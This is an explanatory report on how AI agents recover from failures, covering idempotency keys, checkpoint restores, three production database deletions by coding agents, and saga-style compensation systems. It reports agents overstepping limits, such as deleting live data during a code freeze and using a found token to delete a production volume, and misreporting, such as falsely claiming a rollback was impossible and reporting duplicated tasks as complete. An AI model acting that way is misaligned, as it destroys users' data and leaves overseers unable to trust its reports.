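Many online services can already handle repeated requests. The program attaches an idempotency key, a fixed identifier, to its request, and the service stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result without repeating the action. The payment company Stripe also rejects a request that reuses a key with different details (Li, 2026, *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*).

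Li gives a short proof that such keys are enough to make a service act exactly once. Suppose a program keeps sending a request with the same key until it gets an answer. The service acts at least once, because the program keeps retrying, and at most once, because the service acts on each key only once.

A programmer can easily make an ordinary program do this. The program saves the key before it sends the request, or derives the key from something fixed, such as an invoice number, and after a crash it sends an exact copy of the request. If it generated a new random key after every restart, it too would pay twice.

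An agent's model often writes the key as part of the request. If the checkpoint was saved before the key was written, the restored model has nothing to copy and makes up another. Turning off the model's deliberate randomness doesn't guarantee the same text, because tiny rounding differences in the chips can change what it writes. The model may also reword the payment's description, and then even a service that compares whole requests wouldn't recognise the repeat.

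Strong models usually reuse a key that they can still see. Li tested nine models on six simulated services where requests timed out or failed in other ways, but the tests did not include restoring a checkpoint. For four of the models, offering a key for every action cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. In tests with delayed requests, agents reused the original key 432 times without causing a duplicate, and changed it only twice, causing a duplicate each time. This suggests that, at least for strong models, a restore is dangerous mainly because it removes the key from the agent's context.

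Other agents are less reliable. In a pilot of only 17 cases, reported in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026), a small model gave repeated actions new identifiers even without a restore, and the identifiers didn't detectably reduce harm. The paper also cites an experiment called Rubicon, in which agents changed the key in 29 of 66 recoveries.

The agent could instead check the account before paying again. When a payment had gone through and only the reply was lost, the strongest models in Li's tests did check, and they caused duplicates in 0.5% of cases. But when the service was still processing the first request, the check often found nothing, and the same models caused duplicates in 56% of cases. Waiting works if the service guarantees a short maximum delay. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a policy of waiting an hour avoided duplicates in 84% of cases.

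These agents had at least seen an error message, whereas a restored agent sees no sign that anything went wrong, so it would have to check before every payment whether it had already been made. The user may not find out either, because agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the cases where they had duplicated something.

### How often recovery goes wrong

Zheng and colleagues tested the bank transfer on a simulated bank, using Claude Code running on Qwen3-32B, an open model. All 10 trials with a restored checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 without one did. This is strong evidence that the restore caused the duplicates, but it doesn't show how often they happen, because the researchers tested only one model and placed the checkpoint right before the transfer.

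They also found at least 45 reports of repeated or stale actions across 12 agent frameworks. LangGraph users described tools that ran again when a workflow resumed, CrewAI users described emails sent twice, and users of the automation tool n8n described repeated charges. Some of these problems had causes other than restores, such as two agents working in parallel, so the reports show that duplicate actions are a widespread problem but not that restores cause most of them.

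Restoring an agent doesn't always repeat its last action. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a test in which an agent built with OpenAI's toolkit charged a customer once, and a new process then restored the saved session without charging again. The paper also reports a worse result with LangGraph. After a person approved an action and the agent carried it out, the person resumed the same checkpoint with a changed decision. The agent repeated its first answer and ran the tool again with the old value, duplicating the action the person was trying to change.

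The largest study is by Wu and colleagues. They took 347 tasks from two agent benchmarks, ran each with five frameworks (1,735 runs in all), and restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run. They looked for five kinds of failure:

| Failure of recovery | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs | The agent's records show that it checked a settings file, but the file is back to an unchecked version | 67.2% |
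| The saved parts come from different moments | The conversation includes passing tests, but the files predate the fix | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed since the checkpoint | A saved list of recipients includes someone who has left the company | 11.4% |
| The agent does something different the second time | A random selection of tests misses a bug that the first selection caught | 67.7% |
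| The agent has no record of an outside action | The agent creates a second access key and loses track of the first, which still works | 2.3% |

The researchers counted any difference that could have changed the outcome of the task, which is a low bar, so these percentages aren't rates of harm. The 2.3% is also a poor guide to agents that handle money, because few of the tasks had lasting effects on outside services.

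The researchers found nothing missing and no parts from different moments when they restored E2B's snapshots of the whole machine. All the mismatched parts came from the agents Cline and Hermes, which both save workspace files. But in about half of the E2B runs the agent still behaved differently the second time, and in 55 of the 347 something outside had changed. Saving the whole machine makes the agent's own state more consistent, but it doesn't restore anything outside the machine.

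Trofimov and Novikov studied naturally occurring failures in recorded runs with simulated apps. In these failures, an agent's code failed after some of its actions had taken effect, and the agent rewrote the code and continued without using a checkpoint. They estimate that 24.6% of these recoveries did harm that remained at the end of the run (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Of the 30 harmful recoveries behind the estimate, 20 repeated an action. The others deleted data or took a new, wrong action, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. A check for repeated requests would miss most of these other errors. Nearly all the cases came from a shopping app and most of the models were old, so the rate for current agents could be quite different.

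### Remedies that have and haven't been tested

A record of outside actions is safer where a restore can't change it. Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a second model compares each new request with the log. If only the reference number has changed, ACRFence returns the bank's original answer without paying again. If the recipient has changed, it blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work.

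As of March 2026, the researchers had tested the failure but had only designed the remedy. If Bob is owed another $500, the second model might mistake that payment for a repeat. The log could also miss a payment if the computer crashed after the bank paid but before ACRFence recorded it.

The software around the model could instead choose the idempotency key and store it outside the checkpoint, so that a restored agent sends the old key whatever the model writes. Li built and tested part of this, a program that attaches keys automatically. When every service accepted keys, agents using the program completed 99% of the simulated tasks without duplicates. The program didn't replace keys that a model had changed, and the tests didn't include restores. The program also can't help where a service doesn't accept keys, and in Li's simulation of typical services, only two of the 11 kinds of action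 that needed a key accepted one.

The software could also derive the key from the content of the request. Trofimov and Novikov didn't run this method but calculated what it would have done in their recorded cases. It would have recognised every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 cases, most of them harmless, it would also have treated necessary actions as repeats, for example when an agent emptied a shopping cart and had to add the same product again. A key based on the invoice number would avoid some of these errors, because two invoices for the same amount have different numbers.

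Restoring an agent can also bring back approvals it has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a code that is valid once. If the agent uses the code and someone then restores the agent to the moment after the approval, it has the code again and no record of using it. In simulated tests by Zheng and colleagues, a service that checked only whether the code was genuine accepted it again in both attempts. A service that kept its own list of used codes refused every reuse.

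These tests were tiny, but the remedy is simple, and it's clear why it works, since restoring the agent doesn't change the service's list. But the service has to protect that list when it is itself restored. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about Vault, a program companies use to store passwords and keys, in which a single-use code became valid again after someone restored Vault from a snapshot.

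## Production databases deleted by coding agents

Restoring an agent doesn't bring back data it has deleted. To recover the data, the company needs a separate copy that somebody can access. Between July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents deleted the production databases (the live data that a service runs on) of SaaStr, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS. All three companies seem to have recovered most or all of their data, but two needed help from their hosting companies.

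### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. He was trying out Replit, a service that hosts apps built by its AI agent. He was nine days into building an app around a database of executive contacts, according to an interview with Replit's chief executive quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes. During this freeze, it deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters, and these were the only protection because the development and live versions of the app used the same database. An agent that could test the app could therefore also delete the live data.

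The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and got his data back, as the engineer Jack Vanlightly recounts. Someone who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data. Replit's documentation already described the rollback feature. According to a passage quoted by The Stack (2025), a rollback reversed database changes and discarded everything done since the checkpoint, so Lemkin may have lost some recent work. The contacts were back by the following week, though it isn't clear how long the recovery took.

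Replit's chief executive offered a refund and promised separate development and production databases and better rollback, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). Replit's *Development and production* now describes an agent that reads live data through a read-only copy. This should protect the data much better than another warning to the agent, because the copy rejects deletions regardless of what the agent has concluded.

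### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev's DataTalks.Club offers data engineering courses, and its platform held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. On 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He describes what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

Grigorev used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a list of them in a "state file". He added the new website to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform, which saved him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent had advised him to keep the two apart. The deletion then took several steps:

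1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing platform and began to create everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it.
2. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two.
3. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
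4. The agent announced that it would use Terraform's "destroy" command, since Terraform had created the duplicates. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it run. It deleted the database, the network and the servers.

He knew about the command before it ran and could have stopped it. But what it would delete depended on a file the agent had swapped without his knowledge, so reading the command itself more carefully wouldn't have helped.

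AWS also deleted the automatic snapshots, as the request specified. Around midnight, Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill, and AWS staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev says AWS restored everything, but the last nightly backup he knew of was from 2 a.m. If that was the snapshot AWS found, it would have lacked up to 21 hours of new work.

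He has since made backups that Terraform doesn't control and turned on deletion protection, although he notes that someone can still turn the protection off from the command line. Every night a script restores the latest automatic backup to a new database and runs a simple query on it, which tests whether the backup works and leaves a recent copy ready to use.

Grigorev also stopped letting agents run Terraform. He now reads each plan and types the commands himself, which is stricter than per-action approval, for operations that could delete the whole platform. Limiting an agent's access may matter more than this manual review, and *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Rootly's interview with him, suggests it may also matter more than trying to block every dangerous command. If the agent's login had covered only the new website, the same "destroy" command could not have reached the courses.

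### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. Much of what is public about the deletion comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

By Crane's account, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the software. The agent ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a block of storage at the hosting company Railway. It did so with an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete storage. The volume held the live database, and a single request deleted both the volume and the backups that Railway listed for it. Railway didn't ask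 for confirmation.

When asked to explain the deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed it would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane treats this as a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that models produce such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, so it's weak evidence of why the agent acted.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, gives the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The table combines the two accounts.

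| Date in April 2026 | What happened | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 24, afternoon | The agent deletes the volume | Crane; Abdelwahab confirms the request and the token |
| Within ten minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive | Crane |
| Saturday 25 | Drivers arrive for cars and the rental companies can't find their bookings. PocketOS gets its service running from a three-month-old backup | Crane |
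| Later on Saturday | More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still can't say whether it can recover the data | Crane |
| Monday 27 | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data | Crane's later post; Abdelwahab confirms the recovery |

Other reports differ from this sequence. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) places Monday's announcement two days after the incident instead of three. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The 30-hour figure probably comes from Crane's complaint about the wait for an answer. His customers were already working again when he wrote it, though with large gaps in their records.

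Crane wrote in his first post that three months of reservations were gone, which was true of the database he had at the time. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes his Monday message and describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all its data back. Crane confirms the recovery, but the claim that it was complete comes from Railway, which had an interest in making it.

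The two sides also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway's process didn't make the choice clear and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. Some critics blamed PocketOS for giving the agent so much power. Crane answered that the agent had found the access by itself, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. That is a fair description of what happened, but in practice an agent can use anything it can read.

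Railway had already protected website users against this mistake by delaying deletions for 48 hours, during which the user could cancel them, but deletions made through the programming interface (API) were immediate. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API and now delays the deletion of backups as well. It also promised to make the scope of each token clearer.

### Copies the agent couldn't reach

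| Incident | Instructions to the agent | Backups that seemed to be gone | What brought the data back |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr | Make no changes, repeated many times | All of them, according to the agent | A Replit checkpoint |
| DataTalks.Club | Delete only the duplicates | Every snapshot visible in the account | A snapshot that only AWS staff could find |
| PocketOS | Rules against destructive commands | Every recent backup of the volume | A copy that Railway still held |

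The instructions failed in every case, but the cases became public partly because of those failures. Clear instructions probably prevent many deletions that nobody hears about, as the tests by Qu and colleagues suggest. But instructions can't restore a deleted database, so the recovery at PocketOS would have gone the same way with longer rules or none.

Recovery depended on whether a copy survived the agent's access. At PocketOS, the agent's token let it delete the database and make the backups look unavailable, but not destroy every copy that Railway held. Abdelwahab mentions off-site "disaster backups", which Railway keeps in case a data centre fails, but doesn't say whether the recovered data came from them. At DataTalks.Club, the agent's request deleted the snapshots in Grigorev's account but not the one that AWS staff found. At SaaStr, Replit's checkpoints survived a deletion inside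 the database, but it isn't known whether the agent could have deleted them too.

A backup under the same login as the original protects against a failed disk, but not against an agent using that login. Keeping a copy in a separate account is safer, provided that account's credentials never appear on a machine where the agent runs.

Grigorev and Crane were also lucky. Neither knew that a usable copy existed, and both depended on strangers to find it. Grigorev paid for faster support, and Crane had an audience on X. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a volume in the same way. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway therefore knew about the gap before PocketOS lost its data, and it gave an ordinary customer much less hope of recovery.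 Three recoveries are too few to establish the usual outcome, and much of the damage in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected was permanent.

### Why a good backup loses value

Suppose an agent makes a bad change to a database at time *t*₀, and the company has a perfect copy from just before. At time *t*₁ it restores that copy. If customers and staff have meanwhile made *r* valid writes an hour (orders, payments, new addresses), the restore discards

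lost writes = *r* × (*t*₁ − *t*₀)

The later a company restores a backup, the more valid writes it loses, even though the backup itself has not changed. At 2,000 valid writes an hour, restoring after five minutes discards about 167 writes, and restoring after a day discards 48,000.

If the copy is older than the error, restoring it also loses the writes made between the two. A total deletion limits further losses because the service fails and few new writes come in. After a less obvious mistake, valid writes continue, and a full restore discards them. If the billing agent puts the wrong tax rate on 300 invoices, nobody may notice for a week. A full restore after five minutes would correct the invoices but lose 167 valid writes, which might be acceptable. After a day it would lose 48,000, and the company would do better to leave the database running and fix the invoices individually.

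By the time anyone restores the database, other systems and people have acted on the wrong data. Restoring it doesn't reverse what they did, and may even erase the record that explains why a customer paid an odd amount.

PocketOS's three-month-old backup had no record of newer customers, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to clean up. He spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. When Railway recovered Friday's database on Monday, that copy had the missing three months but not the weekend's work. Someone presumably had to combine the two, and Abdelwahab's post doesn't describe how.

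### Rewind, repair and replay

Computer scientists were working on this problem long before AI agents. In 2003 Aaron Brown and David Patterson of the University of California, Berkeley, described an email server that let its operators undo mistakes without losing the mail that had arrived since. Its undo had three stages:

1. Rewind. The server returns all its stored data to a point before the mistake.
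2. Repair. The operator fixes the cause, for example by correcting a faulty setting or installing a filter that should have been there.
3. Replay. The server carries out again everything that users have done since that point, such as receiving, moving and deleting messages, this time on the repaired system.

Replay is possible because the server records each request before acting on it. The record describes what the user wanted, such as moving a message to a certain folder, rather than which bytes changed on disk, so the same request can still work after the repair has changed the underlying data.

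Rewinding a mail system is difficult when people have already read some of the mail. Suppose a virus gets in, and the operator rewinds the system, installs a filter and replays the week. The filter removes a message that someone opened on Tuesday and perhaps answered. Brown and Patterson's server records what it has shown users. When the replay would contradict that record, the server compensates, for instance by leaving the user a note that explains the change. The user still remembers the message, though, and may have acted on it.

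This method suits email well because people are used to messages arriving late or going missing. It is harder to use in a shop. If an agent sets a price to zero and 50 people order the product, the shop can rewind, correct the price and replay the orders, but the replay would charge customers who had agreed to a free product. The log records their original orders, which they might not have placed at the correct price.

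### Forty-three seconds at GitHub

A GitHub outage in October 2018, which involved no AI agent, shows how little divergence it takes to cause serious trouble. According to the company's analysis, routine maintenance cut the connection to its main data centre on the US East Coast for 43 seconds. The software that manages the databases worked as designed and made servers on the West Coast the primary ones.

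The East Coast databases had accepted a few seconds of writes that had not yet reached the West Coast. The West Coast databases then accepted new writes for about 40 minutes. Each side held valid data that the other lacked, so GitHub couldn't switch back to the East Coast without discarding some of its users' work. Staying on the West Coast databases was also a problem, because programs on the East Coast had to send every write across the country, and many became too slow to use.

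GitHub chose to protect the data and accept a longer disruption. It restored the eastern databases from backups, let them catch up with the western ones, and only then switched back. Service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes, and users sometimes saw outdated information. Afterward, GitHub still had to reconcile the writes that existed only in the East. One busy group of databases had 954 of them, and GitHub expected to reconcile some automatically and contact users about others. About 200,000 automatic notifications to other companies' systems also expired in the queue, and GitHub dropped them.

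All of this happened even though the staff were experts, the backups were good and no data had been deleted. The delay came from having two valid histories of the data. A company that restores an old copy of its database while its customers keep working also ends up with two valid histories.

### What better recovery tools leave unsolved

Point-in-time recovery loses less data than restoring an old backup. The database keeps a base copy and a log of every later change, so it can rebuild its state at any chosen moment the log covers. Replit now offers this for production databases, with seven days of history on its Core plan, according to Replit's *Data recovery*. If an agent deletes a table at 14:03, the company can restore the database to its state at 14:02. This nearly solves the problem when someone notices the deletion at once, as long as the agent can't also delete the history. Restoring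 still discards valid writes made after the chosen moment, so the 48,000 in the example would still be lost. A tax error discovered in the second week would also predate a seven-day history.

If Railway had already introduced its rule delaying deletions, Crane could have cancelled this one within minutes, and PocketOS would have avoided the weekend's disruption and lost almost nothing. But a delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion before it takes effect. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive on a Friday afternoon, the archive will be permanently gone by Sunday afternoon, before anyone is back at work.

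The delay also covers only one way of destroying data. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad), a Railway customer describes losing a production database to a command run inside the database. The volume still existed, so there was no volume deletion to cancel. The customer had no backup of their own and asked Railway to search its disaster backups. An agent with an ordinary database password could cause the same loss, and the hosting company would see only a normal command.

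With a database branch, the agent works on a copy of the database. A person then merges the result if it looks right, as with a pull request, or discards it with almost no effort. In Latent Space's *Railway* (2026), Railway's founder, Jake Cooper, describes copying a whole environment, including production data, making and testing changes there, and then merging them back.

Merging is harder because the original database keeps changing. In the example above, a branch open for two hours misses 4,000 writes. If the agent changes a customer's balance on the branch while the customer pays a bill, someone has to decide what the balance should be, as GitHub did with its stranded writes. Merging the steps that change the data, instead of the changed data, avoids some of these conflicts. A branch filled with real customer data also gives the agent more data that it could leak. The agent also has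 to be kept from reaching the live database. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment but found a token that worked on the live one.

Selective repair seems the best option once an error is more than a few minutes old. The company restores the backup next to the live database, compares the two, and corrects only what the agent damaged, keeping the other 48,000 writes. To do this, it must know which records the agent changed, which it can learn from a good log.

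Copying the old values back isn't always right, though. Suppose a customer owed $80 and the agent changed this to $100. The customer then paid $30, which left $70. Restoring the old value would set the balance to $80 and wipe out the payment. The correct balance is $50, so the repair has to subtract the agent's $20 error from the current figure. That's easy for one customer, but the wrong balance may also have triggered a late fee, which may have triggered a warning letter. The repair would then have to reverse the fee as well, and no change to the database can undo the letter.

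## Undoing a job step by step: sagas and compensating actions

Subtracting the agent's $20 error from a customer's balance is a compensation that someone has to work out after the mistake is made. In a saga, programmers prepare a compensation in advance for each step of a long job, in case the job can't be finished.

### Why a long job can't lock the database

A database transaction is a group of operations that takes effect completely or not at all. The database often locks the records involved until the transaction ends, so that other programs can't read or change half-finished work. Nobody notices a lock that lasts a few milliseconds, but *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) deals with much longer jobs, which hold on to the database's resources and delay the shorter, more common transactions. DevPath's *Long-Lived Transactions and Sagas* adds that long jobs hold these resources even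 while they aren't using them. Agents would be especially wasteful, because they spend much of their time waiting for a model. If an agent locked the last seats on a flight while it compared hotels for ten minutes, nobody else could buy those seats.

Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting the job into short transactions, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, and letting other transactions run in between. Each step *T*ᵢ has a compensating transaction *C*ᵢ. The database system then guarantees one of two outcomes:

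*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ (the whole job succeeds)

*T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₁ (the job stops after step *j*, and the compensations run in reverse order)

The step that failed needs no compensation, because a failed transaction has no effect. An agent can't always rely on this with outside services, because a service may complete a step even though its reply never arrives.

Sagas began as a way to make a single database faster, but they are also useful for jobs that involve several companies, which usually can't share a lock. Reactive Design Patterns' *Saga* explains that a lock shared between separate systems adds a lot of overhead, and is sometimes impossible if the network between them fails. An airline also has little reason to let a stranger's agent lock its seats.

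The drawback of a saga is that other people can see the job half done. *ACTA* (Chrysanthis and Ramamritham, 1992) defines visibility as one transaction's ability to see another's results while it is still running. In a saga, each step's results are visible as soon as that step finishes, which may be long before the whole job does.

This is why a compensation isn't an inverse, even if it puts every record back as it was. Suppose an agent books the last room in a hotel and cancels an hour later. The hotel has a free room again, but a family that tried to book in the meantime has gone elsewhere. As with the customer's balance, the compensation has to allow for what others have done since, so it should add one room to the hotel's current count instead of restoring the old count.

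### Going back or carrying on

Running the compensations is called backward recovery. In forward recovery, the system keeps the finished steps and continues from the point of failure, usually by retrying the failed step. Some agent products already do something similar after a crash. For example, according to Wu and colleagues, an agent built with the CrewAI toolkit can resume from a checkpoint without repeating the tasks recorded there as complete.

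Forward recovery makes sense when the problem is temporary or most of the work is done, but it requires a step that is safe to repeat. Backward recovery requires a compensation for everything that has already happened. Many systems combine the two by retrying a few times and going back if that fails.

A job that stops halfway, neither finishing nor undoing its completed steps, can cause further trouble. *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* gives the example of a trip in which some bookings succeed and others fail. The user may start again and end up with duplicates of the bookings that succeeded the first time.

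### A trip that falls through

Suppose a travel agency's AI agent arranges a visit to a remote factory. It books a flight for $400 and a hotel for $300, charges $700 to the traveller's card, and emails the arrival time to the traveller's colleague at the factory. Then it tries to rent a car, which is the only way to reach the factory, but no company has one available. Forward recovery is impossible, so the agent has to compensate for the four finished steps, starting with the last.

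| Step | Compensation | Order of compensation | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Book the flight | Cancel it | Fourth | An $80 cancellation fee |
| 2. Book the hotel | Cancel it | Third | A $50 cancellation fee |
| 3. Charge the card | Refund the traveller | Second | A charge and a refund on the card statement |
| 4. Email the colleague | Send a correction | First | The colleague may have read the first email and acted on it |

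Undoing the steps in reverse order is safer because the rollback might fail partway. If it stops after the refund, the agency has two unpaid bookings, much as it did after step 2, a state its software should be able to handle. If the agent cancelled the flight first and then crashed, the traveller would have paid for a trip with a hotel but no flight, and the colleague would still be expecting a visit.

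But in reverse order, the agent issues the refund before it cancels the bookings, so it has to find out the cancellation fees first. If the traveller is responsible for them, the correct refund is $570. An agent that simply reversed step 3 would refund $700 and leave the agency $130 short.

By the time the correction arrives, the colleague may have moved a meeting or asked ten people to come in that day.

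Compensations can also fail. If each of the four succeeds 98% of the time, independently, all four will succeed about 92% of the time (0.98⁴), and roughly one rollback in 13 will be incomplete. With ten compensations, the chance of a complete rollback falls to about 82%. Retrying each failed compensation once would raise the chance for four to 99.8%, provided the retries are also independent and a repeated refund doesn't pay twice.

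Real failures probably aren't independent. If the hotel and the flight were booked through the same site, an outage there could block both cancellations and the retries. The 98% might also be too high, since rollbacks happen when something has already gone wrong.

### Why the irreversible step should come last

The agent could have avoided the wrong email by renting the car before sending it. Suppose the other four steps each succeed 95% of the time, independently. If the agent sends the email first, a later step fails and makes the email wrong in 18.5% of cases (1 − 0.95⁴). If it sends the email fourth, with only the car left to rent, this happens in 5% of cases. If it sends the email last, this can't happen because no booking remains that could fail.

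When a job has two irreversible steps, only one can come last. Suppose the flight is non-refundable, so buying it is as final as sending the email. The agent should first complete everything it can cancel, then buy the ticket, and then send the email. The purchase comes before the email because it is more likely to fail, and if it does, the agent can still cancel everything else. Once the agent has bought the ticket, cancelling the other steps would waste it, so the agent should retry the email until it goes through.

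Sometimes the agent can't choose the order of its steps. For example, a hotel may demand a non-refundable payment before it confirms the room. A service can help by offering a temporary hold that expires by itself, so the agent can reserve for free and leave the irreversible purchase until the end.

### Four systems for agents

A programmer can write compensating actions for a fixed sequence of steps, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. Writing recovery code for every possible sequence in advance is impractical, so the system has to match compensating actions to steps while the agent works.

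Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions in *Always-On Agents*. They found more work on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering from errors in it, and they describe rollback as the rarest capability. The survey covers agents' outside actions as well as their stored state, and they don't claim that it is exhaustive.

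*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that logs an agent's actions and compensates for them if the job fails. The paper compares this system with SagaLLM (2025), in which a model plans the whole job, a person checks the plan, and a model turns it into code with a compensation for each operation. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead blocks an action in advance if it can't find an acceptable way to undo it. It also describes STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud services in limited batches and keeps or reverses each batch according to a measure of the fault's severity.

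| System | Who chooses the compensation | When |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A model | While planning, before any step runs |
| STRATUS | An undo agent, using a list of the actions taken | After a batch of repairs |
| RAC | The developer or the tool's maker, or a model if neither has | In advance if a person chooses it, otherwise when needed |
| POLAR | A person who writes rules for each tool | Before the agent acts, though POLAR only looks for a compensation and doesn't run it |

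### How RAC undoes a job

RAC records every tool call and its result in a log that the agent's model doesn't control. If a call fails and the problem looks temporary, RAC retries it. If that doesn't work, it uses a model to find another tool that could do the same job. If that fails too, RAC goes through the log in reverse and runs a compensating action for each completed action. To cancel a flight, for example, it takes the confirmation number from the airline's earlier reply. It then reports to the agent what it has undone, so that the agent doesn't charge a fee for a change that has been reversed.

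Perera and colleagues propose a small addition to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to discover tools, that would let a tool's maker specify the compensation in the tool's description. The description of "book flight" would name "cancel flight" as its compensation, and every agent that used the tool could find it there. This seems sensible, because the maker knows best what the tool does. But the addition contains only the name of another tool, with no place for a cancellation fee or a deadline, and both matter when an agent is deciding whether to undo a step.

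RAC has three weaknesses that matter for irreversible actions:

- If it can't find a compensation, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this because many harmless actions, such as printing text to a screen, have no opposite. But sending an email has no opposite either, so RAC could skip the email to the colleague and report the trip as undone.
- It always undoes the whole job. If the traveller would have accepted a later flight, the agent might have saved the hotel booking.
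- In the published procedure, the rollback stops at the first compensation that fails and reports an error. If the refund failed, the flight and hotel would stay booked until a person intervened.

### What the tests found

Perera and colleagues first tested RAC on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The benchmark counts a task as a success if the agent either completes it or hands the customer to a person with nothing left half done. Handing over is often a good outcome, but an agent that does so with nearly every customer isn't much use. On the airline tasks, an ordinary LangGraph agent succeeded 82% of the time, while RAC and SagaLLM both reached 97%. On the phone tasks, SagaLLM scored 100% but completed only 2% of the tasks, handing over the rest, while RAC scored 99% and completed 99%.

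The more relevant tests involved failures not mentioned in the instructions. In two of them, the agent scheduled jobs on machines that broke down. In the third, it booked flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Flash and with GPT-5.4, a stronger model.

| Task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
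|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary breakdowns | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Permanent breakdowns | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Third booking fails | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

RAC did best overall, but it succeeded in only two of six runs on the group booking, the task that most resembles the failed trip. None of the systems completed that task with the stronger model. Perera and colleagues blame hallucinations for the drop but say that firm conclusions will need more results. With three runs per model, the drop could easily be chance.

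SagaLLM's main problem was that unexpected failures made it replan, and each new plan could lead to more compensations. In an extra test with permanent breakdowns and no limits on its effort, it planned ten times and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. These did no harm in a simulation, but with real bookings each could have incurred a cancellation fee. A rollback system therefore needs a limit on how much it can undo and redo without human approval.

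The comparison may be unfair to SagaLLM, whose published code didn't run properly. Perera and colleagues sent its creators questions, got no response, and repaired the code as best they could, so some of SagaLLM's failures may come from the repairs. Also, three of RAC's four creators work for WSO2, the software company that published RAC's code.

### Can a model choose the right remedy?

A model that has misjudged an action may misjudge the remedy for the same reason. If the billing agent refunds the wrong customer because it has confused two accounts, it may still be confusing them when it tries to correct the refund.

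The objection is weaker when the agent acted correctly and a service failed. Booking a flight was reasonable even if no car was available later, and the remedy is fairly obvious when the agent has a tool called "cancel flight". In most of Perera and colleagues' tests, RAC had to rely on a model to find the compensations. On seven of the scheduling and planning tasks, they also tried a version in which a person had listed the compensations, and both versions succeeded in all their runs, according to the main results.

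That is weak evidence that models can match simple pairs of tools. On two of the tasks, the version with the person's list ran several compensations per run and the other version ran none. Every run still counted as a success, so the score doesn't show whether the compensations were needed. The researchers also didn't report the person's list for the group booking, where choosing and carrying out the right compensations mattered most.

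Models seem to do worse when they have to improvise. In the improvised recoveries that Trofimov and Novikov studied, most of the harm came from repeated actions. RAC avoids part of this problem because it logs what happened and uses fixed software to order the rollback. But a model may still choose the compensating action and fill in its details.

The objection is strongest when the model doesn't detect its own mistake. A payment service will report a refund to the wrong customer as a success, so no error triggers the rollback. RAC can also look for mistakes of meaning, using instructions the developer writes for a model, but the tests Perera and colleagues report involved services that failed. Those tests don't show how well RAC would handle a wrong action that completed without an error.

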